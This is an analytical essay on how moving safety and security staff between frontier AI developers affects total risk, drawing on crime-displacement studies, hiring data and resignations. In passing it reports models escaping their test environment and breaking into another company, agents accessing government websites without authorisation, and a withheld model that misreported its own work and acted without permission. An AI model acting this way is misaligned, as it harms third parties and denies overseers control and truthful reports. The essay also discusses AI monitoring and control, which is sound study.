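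The other developers' security levels are harder to determine. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, puts frontier companies broadly at level 3. The post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* finds Google DeepMind's claim to be at level 2 credible, but finds xAI's claim to be secure against motivated non-state thieves "very implausible". Both companies may have improved since.

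If these ratings are roughly right, a criminal gang that finds OpenAI and Anthropic too difficult may still find an easier developer to attack. A minimum security standard for all developers would change that. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 controls that a developer could put in place within six to twelve months. Elsewhere, RAND has outlined ways to hold companies to such a standard, including government enforcement and certification by an industry consortium.

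None of the developers is close to having enough security to keep out a capable state. A few specialists changing employers won't fix that, so the state will choose its target mostly by whose model it wants.

A developer can also strengthen its defences without taking staff from a rival. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had moved dozens of its own employees to security work, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. Such moves can still displace attacks to rivals. If B in the example had found its new defenders internally, A's chance of being robbed would have stayed at 10%, but the thief would still have preferred A's 10 to B's 9.6. The loss would have fallen from 16 to 10, an offset ratio of 0.63 instead of 0.94. Most of the offset in this example therefore comes from the thief's freedom to choose a target, and the rest from A's loss of staff.

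### What crime prevention studies found

Skeptics of locks and patrols often claim that crime will just move elsewhere, so criminologists have tested for this effect, called displacement, many times. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. The review also looked for the opposite effect, spillover protection, in which crime falls at targets that nobody had protected. Two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence in each test was consistent with either effect (Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, *Appendix A*). The breakdown comes from the Center's *The Evidence on Displacement*.

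| What might shift | Tests | Displacement observed | Spillover protection observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The totals suggest that displacement is uncommon and that spillover protection is just as likely, but the second finding depends on including the tests for a change of place. In the other 300 tests, displacement appeared 28% of the time and spillover protection only 17%. A thief who leaves one AI developer for another is changing targets, and in the tests for a change of target, displacement was more common than spillover protection. Still, two thirds of those tests found no sign of displacement.

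These percentages measure how often displacement appeared, not how much crime moved. Guerette and Bowers could compare the amounts of displaced and prevented crime in 13 of the studies, and on average less crime was displaced than prevented. That corresponds to an offset ratio below 1, though only for crime that moves to another place.

Later reviews measured the effects of hot-spot policing, which concentrates officers on small areas with a lot of crime. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) combined 16 studies of geographically focused policing and found that crime was at least as likely to fall in nearby areas as to move there. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) covered 65 studies, 27 of them randomised experiments. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of 78 tests. The average effect was small, and even smaller in the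 randomised experiments, but surrounding areas tended to benefit too.

Hot-spot policing seems closely similar to moving security staff between AI developers, since a police force with a fixed number of officers has to take them from somewhere. These reviews measure displacement in the streets around a hot spot, not in the districts that gave up officers, so they provide some evidence about how offenders react but very little about what happens to the developer that loses staff.

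### How far this applies to spies

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says displacement depends on offenders' motivation, their familiarity with other targets, and the opportunities nearby. If the local supermarket installs better security, a casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant one. Career criminals and people who steal for money are more likely to look elsewhere, and a state agency with orders to obtain a frontier model is at least as persistent.

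Familiarity matters less online, where distance is no obstacle and an agency that has studied one developer has probably learned something about the others. There are also only a few frontier developers, and their models are fairly similar. All this suggests more displacement among attackers than among burglars.

But switching targets takes time. Even highly motivated offenders have to scout new ones, and RAND describes the most serious state operations as tailored to each organisation they target. If switching takes an agency six months, the model it ends up with may be a generation old. This delay is a benefit of better defences that the one-shot example leaves out.

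The amount of displacement also depends on how many operations the agency can run. Attackers that RAND classes as level 4 can run more than a hundred a year. An agency with that capacity has little need to choose between five developers and is probably targeting all of them already. Displacement should matter more for a state's few top-priority operations, because those use people and tools that it can't easily spread across several developers.

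All of this would be very hard to check. Researchers can miss displacement even in ordinary crime, when offenders move to another jurisdiction or to offences that people seldom report. Displacement is harder to detect in espionage. RAND points out that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of top state attacks they knew of had never become public. So a lack of known thefts at A after its staff left for B would be weak evidence that no thief had switched. The 33% figure for changes of target is probably too low for state thieves, but it's hard to say by how much.

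### Shared suppliers

Developers buy software and equipment from many of the same companies, so their security is less separate than the target-choice example assumes. The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied this kind of problem in *Interdependent Security* (2003), using airlines as an example. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't.

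Suppose an attacker can get in through a developer's own defences with probability p and, independently, through a supplier with probability q. The chance that at least one route works is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). If the developer made its own defences perfect, its risk would fall by p(1 − q). With p at 20%, that is a fall of 18 percentage points if q is 10%, but only 10 points if q is 50%. Weaker suppliers therefore reduce both what a developer gains by hiring people to guard its own systems and what its rival loses when they leave.

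An intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026 shows how an attacker can use the second route. Cathedral, a security startup, was testing Anthropic's defences under the company's bug-bounty programme. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's human researchers failed to break in after a few days of trying, but its AI agents then got in through third-party business software in under 12 hours. Cathedral said it had reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, but not to source code or model weights, and accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules.

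Inc. Russia reports that, according to Anthropic, the researchers turned to outside tools only after attacking Anthropic's own software for several days. Good defences in one place pushed the attacker towards a weaker one, which is displacement within a single target. Cathedral was there to test Anthropic, so the episode can't show whether a thief would have gone to OpenAI instead.

Researchers from Hacktron AI had also entered OpenAI's internal systems in July, through flaws in its developer community, as Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) recounts. Contractors can expose AI models as well as office files. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes how, in April 2026, access given to a third-party contractor let an unauthorised group use Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model.

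Anthropic and thousands of other companies use the software involved in the Cathedral case, according to Big Bang News. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI startup Cognition, called connections to outside applications a serious problem for the whole industry, but thought Anthropic could have handled its suppliers better. Anthropic switched off the affected services until the vendors confirmed they had closed the gaps.

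Those repairs presumably protect the vendors' other customers too, possibly including Anthropic's rivals, so it matters little which developer employs a specialist who finds flaws in common software. Other security work covers only the developer's own systems. For example, Anthropic said that its own monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

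Developers share some weaknesses that none of their security teams can fix. A study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, covered in TIME's *Exclusive Report*, found that many critical data-centre components come mostly or only from China. Moving engineers between companies that depend on the same components doesn't reduce that dependence.

### Copying instead of stealing

A developer with well-guarded weights can still lose much of their value through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is possible because customers have to be able to use the model. RAND counts distillation as a separate path to a model's capabilities and warns that strong defences on one path don't make up for gaps on another. Thiergart and colleagues also include a model's outputs among the assets that need protection.

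How well distillation can replace theft is uncertain. RAND groups distillation with other attacks specific to AI, and most of the experts it interviewed agreed that it was very uncertain how feasible such attacks were in 2024 or would be in the future.

Distillation gives an attacker less than stealing the weights would, because the attacker still has to train a model, which may be weaker than the original. In the earlier example, the thief gave up once no developer offered at least 13. Suppose that distillation is worth 26 to the same thief, with a 50% chance of success. Moving half the defenders to B then leads the thief to copy instead of giving up, so the expected loss falls from 16 to 13 rather than to zero.

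Even this probably overstates the displacement. A company can distil a rival's model while its government tries to steal the weights, so much of the copying would happen however well developers guarded their servers. Stopping distillation is largely the job of staff who look for abusive accounts. A developer that recruits only security engineers may protect its weights well but still lose much of their value as rivals copy the model through its product.

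## Who has moved and what the departing staff take with them

How far the examples above apply to real moves depends partly on which developers are losing specialists and how much each departure weakens them. Hiring data give some indication of which developers are losing people, but they cover technical staff in general. The best measurements of a departure's effects come from studies of university scientists and bank analysts.

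### What the hiring data measure

The most recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that Zeki compiled them in August 2026 from public information, which may miss some people. Google DeepMind now hires about two people for each one who leaves, down from about twelve in the spring of 2023. Of the people who left DeepMind over the previous year, a quarter joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI.

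A year earlier, the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) had found that Anthropic was gaining staff from the same rivals. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire also calculated retention rates, meaning the share of people still with a company two years after joining.

| Developer | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in technical staff since 2022 (Zeki) | Two-year retention (SignalFire) |
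| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – | 64% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |

Much of the difference between Anthropic's 22 hires per departure and DeepMind's 2 comes from growth. A company that grows by a share g in a year while losing a share d of its staff has to hire g + d, so its hires per departure are 1 + g/d. If two companies each lose 10% of their staff, the one growing by 20% makes 3 hires per departure and the one growing by 150% makes 16.

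Zeki's growth rates imply yearly departures of about 7% of the starting staff at Anthropic, 21% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are more recent. DeepMind's growth has probably slowed, which would make 27% too high. So DeepMind seems to lose people at no more than about four times Anthropic's rate, and perhaps much less.

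Company size similarly distorts SignalFire's ratios. If two developers with 3,000 and 1,000 engineers each lose 1% to the other, 30 people go one way and 10 the other. SignalFire acknowledged that some of the imbalance was to be expected, since Anthropic was a fashionable startup and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff. DeepMind's retention rate was also only two points below Anthropic's, so it wasn't losing recent hires unusually fast at the time. The data are self-reported on LinkedIn, and Meta's figure covers the whole company because its AI division has no separate profile there.

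Neither dataset isolates safety or security staff. Zeki leaves out managers and executives, which excludes several of the people below, and the job titles it counts don't include security engineers. It breaks down DeepMind's arrivals and departures by field, showing a net loss in language models and a net gain in robotics, but Nolan gives no such figure for safety. Even if a developer hires two people for every one who leaves, these data don't show whether its safety team is growing or shrinking.

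### The safety and security departures

The largest documented loss of safety staff happened at OpenAI in 2024. That May, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned as joint leaders of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

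In an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, said that only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) were still at OpenAI by August 2024. He didn't think the departures were coordinated and described people as "individually giving up".

At the departure rate SignalFire's retention figure implies for OpenAI as a whole, about four of those 30 people would have left in eight months. Kokotajlo counted about 14. Kokotajlo was a critic who had already left, so the count may be off by a few people, but it is unlikely to be off by ten. Safety staff were leaving faster than ordinary turnover would explain.

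Lilian Weng, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also left in 2024 to co-found the startup Thinking Machines Lab, and has since left that company too. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* cites a report that Weng was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. If the report is correct, OpenAI would regain an experienced employee, but not necessarily one who works on safety.

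In January 2026 Andrea Vallone moved from OpenAI to Anthropic's alignment team to work under Leike. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, Vallone had founded OpenAI's Model Policy research team and spent the previous year on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental distress.

OpenAI's security chief, Matt Knight, resigned the same month without naming a new employer. Storyboard18 reports that Knight joined in 2020 as the company's first security hire, built its security programme, and more recently led work on Aardvark, an AI tool for defending software. Knight is the only security specialist among these cases, probably because security staff seldom publish their reasons for leaving, though they may move as often as safety staff.

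In February, Dylan Scandinaro made the opposite move to Vallone, leaving a safety team at Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. The role covers severe risks from new models, and OpenAI had advertised it with base pay of up to $555,000, according to Tang (2026), in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*. Within days, Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, also resigned. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes Sharma's letter on how hard it is to "truly let our values govern our actions".

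In July Johannes Heidecke, who had succeeded Weng as OpenAI's head of safety systems, left as the company merged its safety and research teams. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) describes a memo in which the chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety harder to coordinate. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead for the second time in less than two years.

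Chen argued that the merger would give safety staff an earlier and more direct say in decisions about models and launches. That is plausible, and the merger put the safety teams under Glaese, who already led alignment research. But an executive who answers for research progress as well as safety has more reason to approve a doubtful model than one who answers only for safety. The merger also makes departures harder to track, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a safety researcher has left the field or just joined another team in the same organisation.

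The most widely read resignation of the year was by Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September and was not a safety specialist. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, a previous employer, of racing towards superintelligence, and was leaving the industry. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic and had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. Coxon worried that a company under enough pressure eventually would. Losing a pretraining researcher slows a developer somewhat and removes little or no protection, so this departure may have slightly lowered the risk at Anthropic.

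David Robinson's departure from OpenAI in October is a clearer loss of safety expertise. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that Robinson had helped draft the preparedness framework, which sets OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. Robinson objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that OpenAI had just dismissed three researchers over sensitive information.

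Of the safety and security staff who left in 2026, only Vallone and Scandinaro clearly went straight to a competitor. In each of the other cases, a developer lost protection and no competitor is known to have gained any, so the offset ratio is undefined.

These cases also aren't a fair sample. Newspapers cover leaders and people who resign with a public warning, but rarely evaluators who quietly change jobs. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* lists ten other senior people who left OpenAI in 2026. At least seven of them had jobs outside safety, such as chief operating officer and head of robotics, so a safety leader's exit isn't by itself evidence of a disagreement about safety.

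### What the old employer loses

The earlier calculation included only the work that a departing specialist stops doing. The specialist also takes knowledge that nobody wrote down. Robinson's successor can read the 12 safety reports, but won't find every concern the team discussed and dropped, or be able to tell from them which test results the team had learned not to trust. Shorter release cycles make this worse, because a successor has less time to learn before the next model is due.

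Supervision is harder to replace than the work being supervised. Senior specialists are the scarcest staff, and each may direct several juniors. If a senior specialist leaves, the juniors who stay may choose worse problems or miss mistakes, so the loss may be greater than a headcount shows.

The old employer also loses someone who might have objected to a bad decision. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that staff objections, including resignations, have often changed what AI companies do, partly because the companies fear that if their staff come to see them as "the bad guys", they will struggle to recruit and keep people. On this view, a specialist has some influence because they could leave, but leaving uses it up.

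Colleagues also sometimes follow departing staff. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon did the same. When Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left to start Thinking Machines Lab, about 20 OpenAI staff joined the company before it was announced, according to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025). Neither group was a safety team, but safety teams are small and close-knit, so they may be at least as likely to leave together.

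A cluster of departures doesn't prove that one person's exit caused the next. Thirteen of the main AlphaFold paper's 29 authors have now left DeepMind, but the company had also reassigned most of the 29 to other projects, which gave them a reason to leave regardless of who else did. The 2024 departures from OpenAI may also have had a common cause, such as the November 2023 crisis in which the board fired and rehired Sam Altman and lost three members who focused on AGI safety. For a developer trying to keep its staff, persuading one person to stay could keep the rest of the team if they would otherwise follow that friend out, but not if they are all reacting to the same management decision.

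Either way, the developer that hires the first person should expect colleagues to follow. In the earlier model, the offset ratio gets worse with each additional person who leaves the same developer, so one hire who brings two colleagues is worse for the public than three hires from three different developers of the same kind.

### Evidence from scientists and analysts

Nobody has measured these losses at an AI developer, but economists have measured something similar among scientists. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied what happened to the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly. Sudden deaths make the effect of losing a colleague easier to isolate because they are unrelated to how well the research was going, whereas people who resign may be leaving a project that was already failing.

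Azoulay and colleagues studied 5,267 collaborators of star scientists who had died, and compared each with a similar scientist whose own eminent co-author hadn't died. After the star's death, the collaborators' quality-adjusted output of papers fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover. The effect on each person was small, but the average star had 47 collaborators, so the combined loss was about as large as the whole output of two to four of them.

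The fall was sharper for people working on closely related topics. It wasn't significantly larger for close or recent collaborators, though we would expect it to be if the main problem were losing help on a current project. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the collaborators had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas. Their figures mostly leave out the effect on students and trainees, so the loss of supervision would be an additional harm.

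These numbers can go into the earlier example, in which ten of developer A's 100 specialists move to an equally dangerous developer B that has ten. If the departures also make A's remaining 90 specialists 5 to 8% less effective, A's risk rises by 0.46 to 0.56 percentage points instead of 0.30. The offset ratio rises from 0.20 to between 0.31 and 0.37, so the move still lowers total risk by a wide margin.

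This estimate is uncertain because a resignation differs from a death. Someone who moves to a rival can still publish, and former colleagues can read the papers, so the loss should be smaller for exportable work. For local work, the loss may be nearly as complete as after a death, since the specialist can't discuss the old employer's systems with the people who still run them. The collaborators in the study were also established scientists with their own laboratories, who probably depended less on the star than a junior researcher depends on a team leader.

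*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, a later paper on the same subject, also found a benefit. After a star scientist died, collaborators published less, but outsiders published more in the star's field, apparently because they had been reluctant to challenge its leader. A safety team that loses a dominant figure might try approaches that person had discouraged. But unlike academic outsiders, who can enter a field with their own grants, outsiders can join a developer's safety team only if the developer hires them.

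The mover can lose something too. Groysberg and Nanda (2004), in *Can They Take it With Them?*, followed research analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Star analysts who changed employers got worse at once, and the decline lasted at least five years. The journal version, *Can They Take It With Them?*, sets out how this varied with the kind of move:

| Kind of move | Effect on the star's performance |
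| --- | --- |
| To a less capable firm, or without teammates | Largest decline |
| To an equally capable firm | Decline for two years |
| To a more capable firm, or with teammates | No significant decline |

On headcount alone, it makes sense to move safety specialists to the developers with the fewest, but those developers probably also have the weakest tools, data and colleagues for safety work, so a newcomer's performance would suffer most there. Taking teammates along would help the mover but take more people from the old employer.

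If the ten specialists in the example were 70% as effective at B as at A, and the harm to A's remaining staff were unchanged, the offset ratio would be between 0.43 and 0.52. That is more than twice the original 0.20, though still well below 1. The 70% is a guess, and alignment research may carry over better or worse than bank analysis. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When ‘Stars’ Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* reports that among American football players, how well performance carries over depends on the position. Someone who studies how models work internally can probably resume work sooner than someone who maintained one company's misuse filters.

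### Whether the people who stay are less cautious

Departures might affect a company more by changing opinion inside it than by removing knowledge. If the most worried people are the most likely to leave, each departure makes the remaining staff a little less worried on average, which may push out the next most worried person. Kokotajlo feared this kind of groupthink at OpenAI, arguing that what seems reasonable inside a company depends on what most colleagues think and on everyone's incentives, so staff naturally conclude that humanity would benefit if their company won the race.

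In a company that doubles in size every year or two, the views of the people it hires soon matter more than the views of those who leave. Suppose that 100 of a developer's 1,000 employees would oppose a risky release, and that they leave at 30% a year while everyone else leaves at 10%. After two years, 49 of the 100 remain, and opponents have fallen from 10% to 6.3% of the remaining original staff. If the developer has meanwhile doubled in size, and 10% of its recruits would also oppose the release, opponents make up 8.6% of the whole company.

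However, recruits may be less cautious than the people they replace. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expressed concern about new people joining for the money rather than the mission. Replacing a veteran objector with a cautious newcomer keeps the share of cautious staff the same but reduces their influence, because a newcomer has less standing to argue with executives.

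Some staff who stay are also concerned. The day after Coxon's announcement, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with it. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but thought the company was trying its best, and stayed. Coxon left despite holding much the same beliefs, so the number of resignations is a poor measure of how cautious the remaining staff are.

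Developers can also answer that they replace the people they lose. OpenAI had an interim successor for Heidecke at once, and had filled the preparedness job earlier in the year. Even Kokotajlo acknowledged that some of the researchers who stayed after the Superalignment team closed had been able to do similar work on other teams. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that a team's research ends when the team is dissolved. It is a weaker reply about total risk, because OpenAI filled the preparedness job with someone from Anthropic, which passed part of the loss on to Anthropic.

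Somebody now has to do the testing and reporting that the leavers did, because even a specialist with no say over whether a model is released can find a dangerous flaw in it. The leavers may have had little influence over decisions, as their own accounts partly suggest. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI was increasingly marginalising people who focused on AGI safety. Playtech.ro's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports that Robinson could have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but found that the team was too busy with current projects to attempt them. If that is right, their departures changed few decisions.

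Some people have more influence after they leave. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days, which grew when AI company chief executives called for a slowdown. Robinson, too, left believing that outside pressure could make developers more careful. If such pressure leads to regulation or a slowdown, it lowers the risk at every developer at once, as published safety research does.

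The effect of a public resignation is much less certain than the loss of a specialist's daily work. Most people who resign don't get an audience of millions, and the effect probably wears off with repetition. Robinson admitted at the start of the essay that resigning from OpenAI in public had become something of a cliché.

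## What specialists can change at the developer they join

A move between developers lowers total risk only if the specialist can do useful work at the new one. The earlier model used a single number, e, for the specialist's effectiveness in the new job compared with the old one. That effectiveness depends on the kind of work and on what the employer allows. Specialists can protect the developer's own models and systems, influence its decisions about releases, do research that other developers can use, or warn people about a danger.

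| Channel | Access | Seniority | Computing power | Management support | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local safety work | Models, code and logs | Low for most tasks | Some, or a lot for monitoring | Permission to change other teams' systems | Other teams reject or undo whatever slows them down |
| Release decisions | Test results before launch | High, or a senior ally | Enough to test the near-final model | Executives who will accept a delay | Tests come too late, or executives overrule them |
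| Exportable research | Frontier models, for some topics | Low to medium | Often a lot | Permission to publish | The developer keeps the results, or nobody adopts them |
| Warning others | Facts about the real danger | Often high, because developers restrict secrets | Little | None, but protection from retaliation | The evidence is unclear or comes too late |

### Safety work with little support

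In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) of Redwood Research describes how ten specialists might work at a careless developer. They are very worried about AI models that pursue goals of their own. Management occasionally mentions AI risk but doesn't take this particular risk seriously. The ten have little political capital, so they have to make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them.

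That restricts them to safeguards that need few resources and don't get in anyone's way, because the company will remove anything that makes another team's work harder. They can still build something complicated, such as a system for monitoring AI agents, if they deal with the complications themselves. They can also collect concrete evidence of danger to win more support. Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from such a company, and usually advises safety staff against leaving a developer that has very few of them.

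Several commenters thought this overrated the ten. One, citing experience at Google, wrote that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make somebody's work harder. Even asking another team for information takes up its time. The commenter made an exception for checking the logs of the company's own AI agents after the fact, especially if the company also learned something it wanted to know from the analysis. The exception is broad, since some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that developers were still using only internally.

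They also disagreed about computing power. Shlegeris imagined the ten getting 3% of the company's supply. An equal share for ten people at a company with about 1,000 researchers would be 1%, but a supporter of the higher figure argued that the ten could justify more because some of their projects would also be useful for other reasons. The commenter with Google experience guessed 0.3%, reasoning that a careless company would value the ten's work less than other research, but thought they could do useful work even with that. Another commenter pointed out that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team and then withheld.

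OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the model activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If a careless developer's internal agents used a tenth of its computing power, monitoring them all this way would take 2% of the total. Ten people would have enough computing power for that on Shlegeris's estimate, but with 0.3% they would have to check a small sample or use a method that needs less.

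Much also depends on who the ten are. Critics expected little from ten safety researchers picked at random, and a defender of the post agreed that some of them would need unusual drive and political skill. The company could also stop hiring people who worry about AI, or move its most advanced work to a small trusted group that excludes them.

The earlier formula shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose ten people leave a developer with 119 specialists, the number Glass.ai estimated for Anthropic, and join an equally dangerous developer that has none. With k = 50, the move lowers total risk if they are at least about 10% as effective in the new job as in the old one, so it could be worthwhile even if Shlegeris's critics are right about most of the obstacles. If returns diminish more slowly, with k = 200, the ten would have to be at least 57% as effective, which looks doubtful under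 the conditions Shlegeris describes.

Shlegeris makes an exception for Anthropic, where many people will try to put reasonable safeguards in place, so one more adds much less. It might still be a good place to do research that others can use.

### Who decides on a release

Safety staff at OpenAI advise the executives who make the decisions. Under the 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, the top executives can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model now has to pass a safety review at each stage, from research to internal use to release. That gives safety staff more chances to object, but they don't necessarily make the final decision.

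Futurism's *Whistleblowers Say OpenAI Broke Promise to Rigorously Test AI for Danger* recounts a Washington Post report that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into a single week and planned the launch party before it knew the results. Employees protested, but the company kept to its May 2024 launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. A member of its preparedness team said there had been enough time because the team had rehearsed, but that the team had agreed not to do it that way again.

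In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that it was also less inclined to quit when a task got difficult. Holding it back therefore meant giving up a real improvement in the product, and it left Anthropic with what Mowshowitz considered a clear lead among the most capable public models.

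This is the best evidence that findings from inside a developer can stop a release, but the decision was fairly easy. OpenAI had released the predecessor less than a month earlier and could keep training from the same base model. A model that misreports its own work is also a bad product, and Sam Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump, and soon after OpenAI had admitted that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. The evidence would be stronger if a developer held back a dangerous model that its customers would have liked.

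A pause in August was more expensive. Two models that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it meant to release, Help Net Security reports. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI said that meeting its stricter security standards had caused significant costs and delays.

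OpenAI paused partly because of the break-in and partly because it had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development, even for a model the company doesn't plan to release. A written threshold like this can give a fairly junior evaluator a lot of influence, because executives who ignore the result have to break their own rule. In 2024, by contrast, staff complained that they had too little time to test. Concrete results probably carry more weight than complaints about the process, although the greater outside pressure in 2026 could also explain why OpenAI acted.

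Seniority doesn't guarantee influence. Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 and got an important leadership position within months. Kim alleges in a lawsuit, described in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), that co-founder Jimmy Ba, Kim's supervisor, rejected the safety mechanisms Kim insisted on and then fired Kim in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. These are one side's allegations, and xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

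Kim says Elon Musk expected proper safety testing but Ba ignored his instructions. Other former employees blame Musk. One of them says in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* that there is "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI and that Musk wanted a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship. The accounts differ on who was responsible, but a specialist would have had a hard time either way. Ten people who stay out of everyone's way might last at such a company, but they probably couldn't stop a launch.

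Staff at developers with much larger safety teams also doubt how much they can change. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside those companies. Some with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly, and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a similar accusation in a California lawsuit against OpenAI, in which the state's attorney general alleges that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

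*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recommends treating influence over a company's culture or decisions as a bonus rather than a main reason to join. That seems right for most recruits. An evaluator whose results trigger a written rule may have more influence over a release than a respected colleague who argues against releasing the model.

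### Research that other developers can use

Researchers inside a developer can work with stronger models, more computing power and well-informed colleagues. But many useful methods began elsewhere. Redwood Research, for example, pioneered AI control, which aims to prevent a model from doing serious damage even if it tries to.

Shlegeris thinks the best place for such research depends on who is ahead. If the leading developer is careless, more responsible companies behind it should perhaps concentrate on research that the leader can adopt, even if this makes their own products somewhat less safe. If several developers are equally advanced and only some are careless, specialists at the careless ones should concentrate on preventing a disaster there and leave the public research to others.

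Someone still has to put published research into practice. Under the earlier formula, every developer benefits from exportable work, even one with no specialists. Suppose instead that a developer with no specialists can't use any of it and has a 10% risk of catastrophe, while another developer has 100 specialists, half of whose work is exportable. If the first developer could use all of that exportable work after hiring one competent person, its risk would fall from 10% to 3.6%. One person could hardly adopt everything, but the first few specialists at a careless developer may reduce risk by much more than their own research does.

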